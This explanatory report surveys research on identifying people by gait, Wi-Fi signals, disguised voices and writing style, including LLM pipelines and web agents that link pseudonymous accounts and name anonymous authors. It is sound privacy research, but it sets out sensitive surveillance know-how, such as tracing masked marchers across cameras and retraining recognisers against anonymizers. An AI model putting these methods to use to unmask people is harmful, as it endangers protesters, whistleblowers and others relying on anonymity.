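Gait recognition software can identify strangers on video by the way they walk, much as people often recognise a friend from behind. It works at a distance, without the walker's cooperation, and can be used when the face is covered.

Gait recognition software first separates the walker from the background in each frame. Many systems keep only a silhouette, a white figure on black, which *DPAGait* (2026) shrinks to 64 by 64 pixels. A silhouette drops color but preserves the body's outline, which a coat can change. Other systems estimate where the joints are and track a moving skeleton, which leaves out clothing but loses body shape. Some fit a 3D body model to the video, which helps correct for the camera's angle. A neural network then turns the sequence into an embedding, and the search works as it does for faces.

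Researchers usually test with closed galleries and report rank-1 accuracy, the share of searches in which the closest entry is the right person.

### Clothes, darkness and new cameras

On CASIA-B, a laboratory collection of 124 people filmed from 11 angles, one system listed in *Watch Where You Move* (2025) reached rank-1 accuracy of 96.9% for ordinary walks, 93.5% for people carrying a bag and 86.5% for people in coats. Identifying people in footage from real places is harder. Gait3D contains 4,000 people filmed by 39 surveillance cameras, and GREW contains 26,000 people. *DPAGait* lists scores of 36.7% on Gait3D and 46.3% on GREW for an older system, GaitSet. The best scores are now 85.6% and 85.8%, from systems that combine silhouettes with skeletons or with labeled body parts.

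SUSTech1K, an outdoor collection of 1,050 people, shows how much depends on clothing and light. These are rank-1 accuracies from the same comparison:

| What the software uses | Ordinary walk | Changed clothes | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes (DeepGaitV2) | 83.5% | 46.3% | 27.3% |
| Skeletons (SkeletonGait) | 55.0% | 24.7% | 43.9% |
| Silhouettes, body parts and motion (MultiGait++) | 92.0% | 50.4% | 45.1% |
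| Many points on the body's surface (DPGait) | 90.3% | 64.3% | 63.1% |

The skeleton system lost more than half its accuracy when people changed clothes, although in theory clothing shouldn't affect skeletons. Loose clothing may make joints hard to locate. Another system, in *Learning A Unified Template for Gait Recognition* (2026), reached 64.8% accuracy when people changed clothes, about the same as DPGait.

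The protection from changing clothes may not last. On CCPG, a dataset of 200 people built around changes of outfit, DPGait still scored 88.6% when people changed clothes. Its training data for that test included many more outfits, which probably taught it to ignore clothing.

Accuracy also drops when a system is used on cameras and people unlike those it trained on. *MMGait* (2026) tested a system on SUSTech1K without adjusting it first, and the system was right 42.7% of the time using silhouettes, or 26.3% when people had changed clothes. But this drop is getting smaller too. In *MHRGait* (2026), adding detailed 3D body movements to a system trained on CCPG raised its score on SUSTech1K from 38.4% to 66.5%.

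All these collections vary the clothes, light or camera, but they don't follow the same people for years, so they can't show how much age, weight or an injury changes a person's walk.

### Identification from a kilometer away

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, runs a program called BRIAR to recognise people from 300 meters or more, through turbulent air, or from drones and watchtowers. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) describes FarSight, a system built for the program. FarSight has separate networks for face, gait and body shape. It estimates the quality of the face image and gives more weight to gait and body shape if the face is blurry.

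The researchers tested FarSight on outdoor footage of 424 people, taken from far away or from above. They searched two galleries of about 880 people each, which they had filmed indoors. In the table, "unreadable" faces were hidden, too small or otherwise unusable. The last two columns give recall at a false positive identification rate of 1%.

| Trace | Right person in top 20, face unreadable | Right person in top 20, face visible | Recall, face unreadable | Recall, face visible |
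|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 43% | 80% | 18% | 43% |
| Gait | 91% | 93% | 22% | 24% |
| Body shape | 79% | 83% | 13% | 17% |
| All three | 91% | 96% | 31% | 55% |

An investigator who reviews 20 candidates would therefore nearly always have the right person among them, even without a usable face. Automatic identification is much less reliable. When the face was unreadable, FarSight missed 69% of people, even at a false positive rate too high for scanning large crowds.

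FarSight is improving fast, however. Using gait alone, the version published in 2024 put the right person in its top 20 matches in 49% of searches with unreadable faces, while the new version did so in 91%. Much of the gain came from building the gait network on a large general-purpose vision model. That network uses color video, so it may be picking up more than the way people move.

### How weak traces add up

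Suppose a database holds 10,000 people, and a masked person's gait rules out 99% of the strangers in it. That leaves about 100 candidates, too many to act on. If body shape alone rules out 95%, it leaves about 500. If the two traits are independent, using them together leaves about five. Knowing that the person lives nearby or was in a certain shop that morning might then leave only one.

Gait and body shape are not fully independent, because a silhouette shows a person's build as well as their movement. The FarSight results reflect this. When the face was unreadable, adding face and body shape to gait hardly changed how often the right person ranked in the top 20, but it raised recall from 22% to 31%. The extra traces therefore mainly helped the system reach the confidence needed to give a name.

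Covering the face is still worth doing, since FarSight's recall was 55% with faces visible and 31% without. But the same camera also records other traces, such as gait and body shape. Someone trying to identify a person can use another of these traces by running more software on footage they already have, while the person has to hide each additional trace and keep it hidden.

### Wi-Fi as a sensor

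Radio signals can be used to identify people without a camera. Many Wi-Fi routers have several antennas and aim their transmissions at each device, a technique called beamforming. To help the router aim, phones and laptops regularly report how its signal reached them. A person walking through the room absorbs and reflects some of the signal, which changes these reports even if that person isn't carrying a phone. Devices send the reports unencrypted, so anyone in range can record them with an ordinary Wi-Fi card, without the network's password.

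Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025), in *BFId*, tested this at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology with 197 people recruited from a student panel. They had participants walk past antennas at four fixed positions in five ways: normally, quickly, with a backpack, carrying a crate and through a turnstile. Technical problems left usable reports for 161 people. A simple neural network trained on 80% of the normal walks identified the walker in the rest with 99.5% accuracy, compared with 0.6% for random guessing. The network also recognised people reliably on the other four kinds of walk, though less well when they hurried or used the turnstile.

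The researchers also checked whether the network had simply learned what the room was like during each session. They gave it recordings of the empty room made between participants and allowed it two guesses. It picked the participant recorded just before or after in only 2.3% of cases, so it had probably learned something about the people themselves.

The model may have identified people partly by their clothes. Each session lasted up to an hour, so people probably wore the same shoes and clothes in the training and test walks. The researchers had asked participants not to wear baggy clothes, skirts, dresses or heels. They list long-term reliability, moving objects and interference from other networks as open questions. The model could only choose among the 161 people it had trained on, so the test doesn't show what it would do with a stranger.

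The method's most important limit is that it depends on the position of the antennas. When the researchers trained the network on reports from one position and tested it on reports from the others, accuracy fell below 5%, because the network had learned how each person disturbs one signal path. Unlike face recognition, which can search for a photo in footage from any camera, this method needs new recordings of the same people at every new location.

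That may not matter to someone trying to identify people at a single place. Todt and colleagues imagine a state monitoring the Wi-Fi of a coffee shop on the way to protests. On ordinary days, a passer-by's phone sends out an address that the state can use to label their walk. If they leave the phone at home on the day of a protest, as civil rights groups often advise, their walk could still link them to the protest.

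Other Wi-Fi studies also use small groups. *WhoFi* (2025) tested 14 people in one area. *ARGUS* (2026) used a public dataset of 154 people and kept neighboring slices of a recording from appearing in both training and test data, since near-identical slices would inflate the measured accuracy. According to *Differentially Private Feature Release for Wireless Sensing* (2025), surveys have found that changes in the room, or several people moving at once, can affect accuracy.

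### Hiding a walk

Changing clothes is the easiest defense, and on SUSTech1K it cut the accuracy of the systems in the table by 26 to 42 percentage points. In earlier work described in *On the Learnability of Footwear Robustness* (2026), changing shoes lowered the average accuracy of five footstep-recognition systems by 14 points. Neither defense brought accuracy close to chance. Walking differently is harder to keep up, and *Understanding Person Identification through Gait* (2022) found that the features of a walk depend on one another, which makes it difficult to suppress just one.

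People who publish video can alter it to make gait harder to recognize. *GaitGuard* (2023) covers the lower body with its average color in real time in video from mixed-reality headsets, which reduced the accuracy of gait profiling by up to 68%. *StablePrivacy* (2026) replaces the whole person with an invented one in the same pose. This cut rank-1 gait accuracy only from 24.7% to 13.0%, because preserving the pose also preserves much of the walk.

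*GaitProtector* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a video diffusion model to change how a person appears to walk. It redraws the person's silhouettes so that the embedding moves away from the real walker and toward a chosen other person. On CASIA-B, this cut average rank-1 accuracy across three recognition systems from 87.2% to 20.0%, and nearly half of the altered walks matched the chosen person. Because these matches could cause trouble for that person, Duan and colleagues recommend using a volunteer or an invented walker.

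Altering the walk also makes the video less useful. A program that detects scoliosis, a curvature of the spine, was right about 91.4% of the original clips and 74.2% of the altered ones. Altering 30 frames takes about three minutes on a powerful graphics processor, so an hour of video at 25 frames a second would take about 150 hours.

These accuracy figures probably overstate the protection. Duan and colleagues tested what they call an adaptive adversary, but it only converted the altered silhouettes back to pure black and white. They did not retrain the recognition systems on altered walks. The test of *StablePrivacy* also used a ready-made gait recogniser. An operator who knew which tool a publisher had used could retrain a recogniser against it, as researchers did with Fawkes.

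*A False Sense of Privacy* (2023) argues that every test of anonymization should include retraining the recognizer on anonymized data. In its experiments on faces, this retraining improved recognition for all but two of the anonymization methods. Results also depend on which recognizer is used. *Privacy-Protecting Techniques for Behavioral Biometric Data* (2021) describes a gait anonymizer that cut accuracy from about 100% to 4% against one system but only to 29% against another.

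Defenses against Wi-Fi identification are less developed. Asking devices for fewer reports barely reduced the accuracy of the Karlsruhe network. Encrypting the reports would require changing the Wi-Fi standard, could make devices incompatible, and wouldn't stop anyone who had the Wi-Fi password. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) describes transmitters that researchers have built to add noise or imitate a moving person, but Todt and colleagues say the noise-based defenses exist only as prototypes on special radio equipment and would probably slow the Wi-Fi network down.

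*Protecting Human Activity Signatures in Compressed IEEE 802.11 CSI Feedback* (2025) proposes applying differential privacy to the feedback reports, which would work within the existing standard. The method is meant to hide what people are doing, so its value against identification is uncertain. *Path to Diversity* (2026) still lists protections in the signal itself as future work. A passer-by can't install any of these protections, because they depend on whoever owns the router and the devices connected to it.

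### Who has a gallery of walks?

The best argument that gait is not yet a serious threat to anonymity is that gait galleries are small. CASIA-B, CCPG and SUSTech1K together contain fewer than 1,400 people, and even GREW is tiny compared with the 12 million people in NIST's face tests. Accuracy falls as a gallery grows, and small tests don't reliably show how fast. Governments collect photos of passport applicants but don't film them walking.

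Evidence from real investigations is thin too. In October 2026, police in India arrested a man over an attack on an 82-year-old woman after studying footage from more than 80 cameras. They identified him by his walking style, according to The Hitavada's *Walking style analysis helps cops nab attacker* (2026). But they also used AI tools and "technical data", and it's unclear from the report whether software or officers compared the walks. The arrest doesn't prove that the match was right.

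But an operator with many cameras could build its own gallery. Whenever a camera sees someone's face clearly, face recognition can supply the name, and the clip becomes a labeled example of their walk. FarSight's combined record of face, gait and body shape takes 0.041 megabytes, so records for a million people would need only 41 gigabytes. Processing the video is harder, because FarSight handles about seven high-definition frames a second, fewer than most cameras record.

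To identify a masked marcher, the operator could use gait and build to trace the person back from camera to camera until it reaches footage from before the mask went on. This often doesn't require a large gallery, because each step compares the marcher only with people who were nearby a few minutes earlier, and the marcher was usually wearing the same clothes then.

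## Can a voice be disguised without losing the words?

A broadcaster can cover a witness's face completely, but the audience has to understand what the witness says, so part of the voice must remain audible. Voice anonymization software tries to remove whatever identifies the speaker and keep everything else.

### How software recognizes a voice

Speaker recognition works much like face recognition. A network learns to tell many speakers apart, and the values in its last hidden layer for a given recording are that recording's embedding. Embeddings of the same person should be similar even if the words differ. Voice researchers usually call whoever is trying to identify the speaker the attacker.

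Researchers usually report the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold θ where false matches and missed matches are equally common:

EER = P_fa(θ) = P_miss(θ)

P_fa is the share of different-speaker pairs that the software labels as the same person, and P_miss is the share of same-speaker pairs that it labels as different people. The equal error rate is the value at which the two are equal. At 50% the software does no better than chance, so a higher rate means better protection. On undisguised speech in the field's standard test, the rate is 4.6% overall, 8.8% for women and 0.4% for men, so the women had some protection even before their voices were disguised.

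The equal error rate applies to each comparison, so at a rate of 25%, a search through 1,000 people would wrongly match about 250 of them. A single short recording would therefore rarely be enough to identify the speaker.

### The VoicePrivacy Challenge

Most of the evidence comes from the VoicePrivacy Challenge, a competition that speech researchers have run every two years since 2020. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao et al., 2026) reports the 2024 results for 36 programs from 13 teams. Each program had to change the voice in a recording while preserving the words and the emotion. It had to either choose the new voice separately for each utterance (a short stretch of speech), without knowing who was speaking, or use one voice for everybody. If each person were always given their own new voice, an attacker could learn to recognize it.

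The organizers measure usefulness in two ways. For the words, they run speech recognition software on the disguised recording and calculate the word error rate:

WER = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

For emotion, a program labels each utterance as angry, happy, sad or neutral. Its score is its average success rate across the four emotions, so guessing gives 25%. Original speech has a word error rate of 1.85% and an emotion score of 71%.

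The privacy test uses 40 people reading English audiobooks, and the emotion test uses ten actors. The recordings are clean, with one voice at a time, so the scores may not apply to a bad phone line or a crowded room.

### What the attacker knows

An "ignorant" attacker doesn't know about the disguise and compares the disguised recording with ordinary recordings of known people. A "lazy-informed" attacker has a copy of the anonymization program and runs the known recordings through it, so that both sides of the comparison have the same distortions. A "semi-informed" attacker also disguises a large collection of labeled speech (104,014 utterances by 921 people in the 2024 rules) and retrains the recognition software on it, so that the software learns which traits survive the disguise.

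Retraining makes a large difference. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LiveAnon*, compare four programs that disguise speech while the person is talking:

| Program | EER, attacker has not retrained | EER, attacker has retrained |
|---|---|---|
| DarkStream | 47.3% | 21.8% |
| TVTSyn | 47.6% | 14.6% |
| Stream-Voice-Anon | 47.2% | 15.9% |
| LiveAnon | 48.8% | 32.3% |

All four look nearly perfect and about equally good against the first attacker. Even a test that retrains the attacker can mislead if the researchers train it badly. *The risks and detection of overestimated privacy protection in voice anonymisation* (2025) found published results that exaggerated the protection by up to 74%.

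### Ways of changing a voice

The simplest method alters the sound directly and needs no training data. The throat and mouth strengthen certain frequencies, called resonances, and these differ from person to person. One of the challenge's baselines (sample programs that the organizers supply) cuts a recording into short frames, estimates the resonances in each and moves them:

new φ = φ^α

Here φ is the frequency written as an angle, with 1 radian equal to about 2,500 hertz, and α is a random number between 0.5 and 0.9, drawn once per utterance. With α at 0.8, a resonance at 500 hertz moves up to about 690, and one at 4,000 hertz moves down to about 3,650. The program then rebuilds the sound.

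This method gives almost no protection against an attacker who retrains. In *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues report an equal error rate of 4.7%, compared with 3.9% for original speech, while the word error rate rises from 1.8% to 10%.

A more ambitious method replaces the speaker embedding. The program separates a recording into the speech sounds, the rise and fall of the pitch, and an embedding of the voice. One baseline then finds the 200 voices in a pool least like the speaker's and averages the embeddings of 100 of them, chosen at random. A neural synthesizer generates speech from this artificial embedding and the original sounds and pitch.

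The separation is never complete, so the part meant to hold only speech sounds also carries some of the voice. A multilingual program of this type in the 2026 plan had an average equal error rate of 2.4%, compared with 5.5% for undisguised speech. The disguise made people easier to recognize, probably because the attacker had tuned its software to that program's output. Some designers therefore round each sound feature to the nearest entry in a fixed list, which discards fine detail, including much of the voice. B5, a 2024 baseline that does this, reached an equal error rate of 34%.

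*DP-VOXLET* (2026) adds random noise to the speaker embedding, with a mathematical guarantee of privacy. On the 2024 test, the equal error rate was 4.6% without noise, 34.0% with a little noise and 41.2% with twenty times as much. The word error rate stayed below 4%. Even very heavy noise left the equal error rate short of 50%, the rate for random guessing, so some of the speaker's identity probably remains in parts of the speech that the noise doesn't change.

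Other programs convert speech into tokens, much as a language model does with text. One set of tokens encodes what the person says, and another encodes how a voice sounds. The program gives a model the speaker's content tokens and a short sample of someone else's sound tokens. The model continues that sample, generating sound tokens for the speaker's words in the other person's voice, and a decoder turns them into audio.

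The most drastic method keeps only a transcript. Speech recognition software writes down the words, and a speech synthesizer reads them aloud in a different voice. These are some of the 2024 results, all against an attacker who retrained:

| Method | EER | Word error rate | Emotion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speech | 4.6% | 1.85% | 71% |
| Voice replacement with added emotion features (T9) | 34.5% | 2.4% | 61% |
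| Speech tokens (T10-2) | 40.4% | 3.2% | 61% |
| Random mix of transcript and voice replacement (T8-5) | 41.3% | 3.2% | 47% |
| Transcript only (T8-1) | 49.5% | 3.75% | 31% |

The transcript method protects privacy almost perfectly, but its emotion score is barely above guessing, and the software recognized almost none of the sad utterances as sad. A transcript also loses emphasis, so "I didn't take the money" looks the same whether the speaker stressed "I" or "take", even though the meaning changes.

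T10-2 seems to offer the best compromise, but its developers did not prepare the attacker's training data as the rules required, which may have weakened the attacker and inflated the score. The random mix sends some utterances through the transcript and others through a weak kind of voice replacement that typically scores no more than 10% on its own. Someone who speaks for more than a few sentences will probably have at least one utterance that got the weak treatment, which can't be seen from the mix's average of 41.3%.

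### What the disguise leaves behind

Rhythm and melody identify people surprisingly well. Two of the multilingual baselines for 2026 both write a transcript and read it in an artificial voice, but one also copies the speaker's timing, pitch and loudness, with some random changes. Their equal error rates were:

| Language | Timing, pitch and loudness copied | Transcript only |
|---|---|---|
| French | 16.6% | 46.5% |
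| Spanish | 10.0% | 45.7% |
| German | 12.1% | 47.3% |
| English | 8.5% | 22.7% |

The first program garbled the French so badly that 44% of the words were wrong, yet speakers could still be identified. In *Exploiting Context-dependent Duration Features for Voice Anonymization Attack Systems*, Tomashenko, Vincent and Tommasi built attacks that use only how long a speaker holds each sound in a given context.

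It is less clear why the transcript method did so much worse in English, and the organizers give no explanation. The attacker's software may have been better at using whatever identifying information was left because the organizers had trained it on disguised English audiobooks.

Accent survives most kinds of voice replacement because it is part of the speech sounds, which the program is designed to preserve. *VoxGuard* (2025) found that simple attacks could recover speakers' gender and accent almost perfectly after anonymization. Neither identifies a speaker on its own, but each narrows the set of possible speakers. Background noise can do the same, as when a microphone picks up a station announcement.

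A speaker's words can also identify them. *VoxATtack* (2025) describes an attack that combines the sound of a recording with its transcript. *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization* (Dufour, Magron and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the words alone were enough to identify some of the challenge's test speakers. Those speakers were reading audiobooks, so the software may have matched two passages from the same book. In conversation people choose their own words, which can identify them even in writing.

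A program can also remove names, dates, places and similar identifying details from the transcript before it reaches the synthesizer. *Toward Complete Speaker Anonymization* (Kacprzak, Thebaud and Dehak, 2026) tests such filters on a set of simulated dialogues. The filter with the best overall score found about 59% of these details, so a caller who relied on it would have to assume that some got through.

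### Better attackers, same recordings

After the 2024 challenge, the organizers invited teams to attack the programs. In *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge*, Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2025) report that 11 teams attacked seven programs, four of which had earlier equal error rates above 40%. The best attacks lowered the equal error rates by 7 to 18 percentage points, or 25% to 44% of their original values. The team that won against six of the seven programs adapted an already trained speaker recognition network to the disguised speech, which is not a very demanding method.

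The best programs still scored above 25%, which the organizers call moderate protection. The seven did not include the transcript-only program, so its near-perfect score has not been scrutinized in the same way.

The 2026 challenge made the stronger kind of attacker standard. This attacker starts with a model trained on 94,000 hours of speech, then trains it on about 9,000 hours of converted voices and finally on the output of the program under attack. The B5 baseline, which scored 34% in 2024, scored 21.3% against this attacker. Part of the drop may come from a change in the test, which now also compares men's recordings with women's. LiveAnon fell from 32.3% to 18.0%.

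Even these figures may overstate the protection, because an attacker often has more than one utterance. Dufour and colleagues disguised recordings of 4,949 people with two of the challenge's baselines, including B5, and tried to match each person against galleries of 21 to 22,024 known speakers. For most speakers, a single utterance, about five seconds long on average, was almost never enough for the attack to find them. With five utterances, about 25 seconds of speech, the attack ranked most speakers first in every attempt, even with the largest gallery. The attacker is wrong fairly often about a single utterance, but the errors largely cancel out when several are combined.

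People can't easily tell whether they are at risk either. Dufour and colleagues tested 18 combinations of attacker, anonymizer and amount of speech, and identified the quarter of speakers who were easiest to match in each. Only five people were in that group every time, but 87% were in it at least once, so passing one test is weak evidence that a particular voice is safe. *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure* (2026) measures how much the embeddings, pitch and speech sounds reveal, without relying on a particular recognition program. It found leaks in the 2024 programs that the equal error rate had missed.

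### Live calls and stored recordings

A caller can change programs between calls, so a method that researchers have broken need not expose later conversations. Retraining also requires the attacker to know which program the caller uses and to get a copy of it, which is harder if the caller switches often or uses an obscure program.

But this kind of secrecy now protects speakers less than it did. Under the 2024 rules, an attacker who had a copy of LiveAnon but had not trained on its output had an equal error rate of 48.8%. Under the 2026 rules the rate was 26.1%, because software trained on many kinds of converted voices can better handle a kind it has not encountered.

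Live disguise also has to be fast. On a powerful graphics card, LiveAnon delays speech by half a second, or about a third of a second in a quicker version. Kacprzak and colleagues' transcript method takes about 0.7 seconds to start speaking, and its output lasts a third longer than the original, so a minute of continuous speech takes 80 seconds to play back. About 11% of the words come out wrong, compared with under 4% for the best transcript program working on finished recordings.

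Its high equal error rates of 44% to 48% probably overstate how well it hides the speaker, because Kacprzak and colleagues trained their attacker on disguised speech from the 2024 challenge, not on the output of their own program. For a helpline or remote therapy, where they suggest using it, the loss of emotion may matter more than the error rates, since the counselor would hear a calm, even voice whatever state the caller was in.

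If the other party records the call, the caller loses the advantage of being able to switch disguises. As with a poisoned photo, an attacker can save the recording until better software is available. For example, an interview that a radio station disguised with B5 in 2024 still has the same disguise but can now be attacked with newer software.

For anything that will stay public, the transcript method is therefore safer, because later software can't recover a pitch or rhythm that the file never contained. A journalist can often accept the flat voice, and can describe in the narration how the person sounded. But the recording still contains the speaker's choice of words, which any later method can analyze.

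## How well can AI name the author of an anonymous text?

A transcript removes the voice but keeps the speaker's choice of words, and scholars have long used word choice to work out who wrote an unsigned text. The classic case is the Federalist Papers, essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published under a shared pseudonym in 1787 and 1788 to win support for the US Constitution. Hamilton and Madison disputed the authorship of twelve of them. In 1964 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace compared how often each man used common words that have little to do with a text's subject.

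Hamilton wrote "upon" about three times per thousand words, and Madison about once in six thousand. If writers used the word at random, a 2,000-word essay by Madison would have a 72% chance of containing no "upon", and one by Hamilton a 0.25% chance. The word's absence would then favor Madison by nearly 300 to 1. Real writers use words in clusters, which weakens the odds, and Mosteller and Wallace allowed for this. After combining the evidence from many words, they concluded that Madison had almost certainly written all twelve disputed Federalist papers.

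Choosing between two possible authors takes one bit of information, while choosing among 100,000 takes about 17. Arvind Narayanan and colleagues tried the harder task in *On the Feasibility of Internet-Scale Author Identification* (2012). They measured letter frequencies, common words and patterns of grammar in 100,000 blogs, then tried to match posts they had set aside to the right blog. The right blog came first about 20% of the time and in the top 20 about 35% of the time. When the software answered only if it was fairly sure, more than 80% of its answers were right, but it correctly identified only half as many posts.

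Two studies from 2026 use language models and get much further, each relying on a different signal. Lermen and colleagues link accounts using personal details that people let slip over many posts. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, give a model a single text and ask who wrote it, so the model can use only that text and what it learned about the writer in training.

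### Linking accounts by what people reveal

In February, Lermen and colleagues published a pipeline that extracts personal details from people's posts, searches for a shortlist of similar profiles, reasons about which is the best match, and calibrates a confidence score. They modeled it on the Netflix attack, which needed ratings and dates that a program could compare directly and could only accept the nearest record or give no answer. In the new pipeline, a cheap model can pick anyone on the shortlist, and a stronger model then checks the match.

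Their main test started with a known person and looked for that person's pseudonymous account, as a stalker might. They collected 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts. The pipeline then had to find each person's account among about 89,000 active Hacker News users. For comparison, they adapted the Netflix method to 332 attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages.

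| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Full pipeline, low reasoning effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| Full pipeline, high reasoning effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, the best version found about 445 of the 987 people and made four or five mistakes. The paper also gives a recall of 33.0% for the same pool and precision without explaining the difference, so it is safer to say that the method found between a third and a half of them. The 0.1% figure probably understates how well older methods work, because job histories lack the dates and ratings that the Netflix attack relied on, and the test included no stylometric program.

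Embeddings often put the right account on the shortlist but are a poor guide to which matches are certain. The reasoning stage is better at this, which is why it helps most when the operator can tolerate few errors. It also slows the decline in accuracy as the pool grows. These are the recall figures at 90% precision:

| Candidates | Full pipeline | Embedding search alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% |
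| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% |
| 1 million (extrapolated) | 45.1% | 12.1% |
| 100 million (extrapolated) | 27.4% | 0% |

For the extrapolated rows, Lermen and colleagues fitted a straight line to the measured results:

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(N)

where N is the number of candidates. Each tenfold increase costs about nine points. A million is about eleven times the largest pool they tested. At a similar distance, the forecasts that Rocher and colleagues made for machine-learning systems with a different formula were typically off by ten points, so a recall anywhere from 35% to 55% would be unsurprising. The figure for 100 million lies more than a thousand times beyond the data and is close to a guess. The line could also bend downward, because only 100 candidates reach the reasoning stage, and no model can pick an account that the search has left off the shortlist.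 The measured results show no clear sign of this up to 89,000, and an operator could pay for a longer shortlist.

To test more people, the researchers split the histories of 5,000 Reddit users in two, discarded a year in the middle, and had the pipeline match each early half to its later half among 10,000 candidates. It matched about a third of the users at 99% precision. By extrapolation, they estimated that it would match about 35% at 90% precision among a million candidates, though they say the margins of error are large. Two halves of one account are also probably more alike than a person's public account and a secret one.

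In all these figures, every person searched for had a match in the pool. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their method would still reach about 9% recall at 90% precision if only one account in 10,000 had a match, but they had too little data to support this. To reach that recall and precision, the method could wrongly match no more than about one in a million of the accounts that have no match, and they tested only 5,000 such accounts. Even with no errors in 5,000 trials, the true error rate could be as high as one in 1,700, which would put precision below 2%.

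A test on film fans measured how small disclosures add up. The researchers separated what 9,781 people had posted in Reddit's main film forum from what they had posted in five smaller ones, and kept only their opinions of films, not details such as jobs or cities. At 90% precision, the pipeline linked the two sets of posts for 3.1% of the people who had mentioned just one film in both places, and for 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

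### Would it work on people who are hiding?

Testing the method on people who are hiding would expose them, and as Lermen and colleagues point out, nobody could check the answers. The researchers instead used people who had linked their own accounts and may therefore have cared less about anonymity. The cleaning step also left in employers, universities, interests and colleagues' names, some of which a careful person would never post.

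Their web-searching agent named 226 of 338 Hacker News users at 90% precision, for $1 to $4 each. It did worse on Reddit, where it named 13 of 25 academics correctly and five wrongly. It found only nine of 36 people who had posted their LinkedIn pages in a forum about software careers, with one mistake. Many of the 36 had written general comments about software without mentioning an employer or a project, which left the agent little to search for.

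The test closest to a real case used interviews that Anthropic, the AI company, had published after removing some identifying details. An AI agent tried to identify 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. It named 11, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct after checking by hand, though they had no list of the true identities to confirm them. That is a serious failure of the redaction, but scientists who describe published work are unusually easy to find.

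Lermen and colleagues concede that recall would probably be lower for typical pseudonymous accounts, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over. Even if it does, precision would fall. If the agent had found only 10% of the 338 Hacker News users and made the same 25 mistakes, 58% of its guesses would have been right. An operator could require more confidence before accepting a name, but would then identify even fewer people.

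Memorization is a smaller worry. The models had probably seen Hacker News and Reddit posts in training, but LinkedIn profiles are less likely to have been in the data. Recall at high precision also rose when the models reasoned for longer, which suggests that they were doing more than remembering. For someone trying to identify an author, a remembered link between two accounts is as useful as an inferred one.

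### Naming a writer from one text

In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes giving three chatbots an unsigned passage she had written about a pupil's progress in writing. Claude correctly named Piper as the author, while ChatGPT guessed Freddie deBoer and Gemini guessed Duncan Sabien, who are also writers. Piper had published on education before, which may have helped Claude, and one success by one chatbot is weak evidence. Desai and colleagues have since run much the same test on 18,677 texts.

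The researchers gave each model a text and asked for the author's name and a confidence level. The models had no web access, list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing. They removed bylines and other direct clues. They also avoided ordinary chat apps, because in an early run a coding tool had quoted its account owner's email address when attributing a text the owner had written.

The texts were either private or new, so the models could not simply have memorized who wrote them. The largest set was 15,136 reviews by 3,342 researchers for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which had never made the reviews or the reviewers' identities public. One co-author, Hal Daumé III, had co-chaired the conference's program. He ran that part of the study himself under ethics approval, so that nobody else on the team saw the reviews. These are the shares of texts whose author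 each model named:

| Texts | Number | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% |
| Private reviews by six researchers | 398 | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% |
| New papers on language and computing | 120 | 46.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% | 22.5% |
| New short stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% |
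| New Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% |
| New signed reviews in journals | 1,559 | 21.4% | 15.2% | 16.9% | 13.0% |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only model in the test that anyone can download, scored below 8% on every set. The ICML scoring accepted abbreviated first names and missing middle names; with only exact matches counted, Fable scored 50.2%. For papers, naming any one co-author counted as correct. The figure for journal reviews is low partly because of AI-written reviews. A detector labeled about half of the reviews as machine-written, and Fable named the reviewer for 39% of the rest.

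On Reddit, the correct answer was a username, not a real name. This still matters to someone who opens a second account to write about an illness or an employer, because a model may be able to identify their usual account. Anyone who wanted their real name could then read that account's full history for clues, as Lermen and colleagues' agent does.

### Whom the models recognize

The 55% for ICML reviewers says little about the chances of an average person. Machine-learning researchers publish a great deal online, and Fable did far worse on writers with less of a public record. On Reddit, its success depended on how active a user had been in the same forum over a year:

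| Posts and comments in the forum | Comments tested | Username named |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 13% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 54% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 69% |

Even these users are not typical. The researchers used only comments of at least 200 words, from 32 forums where people tend to write at length. Fable named 79% of the commenters in a forum about the C++ programming language and 13% in one about anthropology. Heavy users also supplied more of the comments. Fable named 26% of the 860 users at least once.

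The same pattern holds for fiction. Fable named the author of all 34 stories by writers with more than 10,000 ratings on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books, but of only 4% of stories by people without a profile there. One of the 34 was a new *New Yorker* story by Joyce Carol Oates, which Fable attributed to her with 93% confidence.

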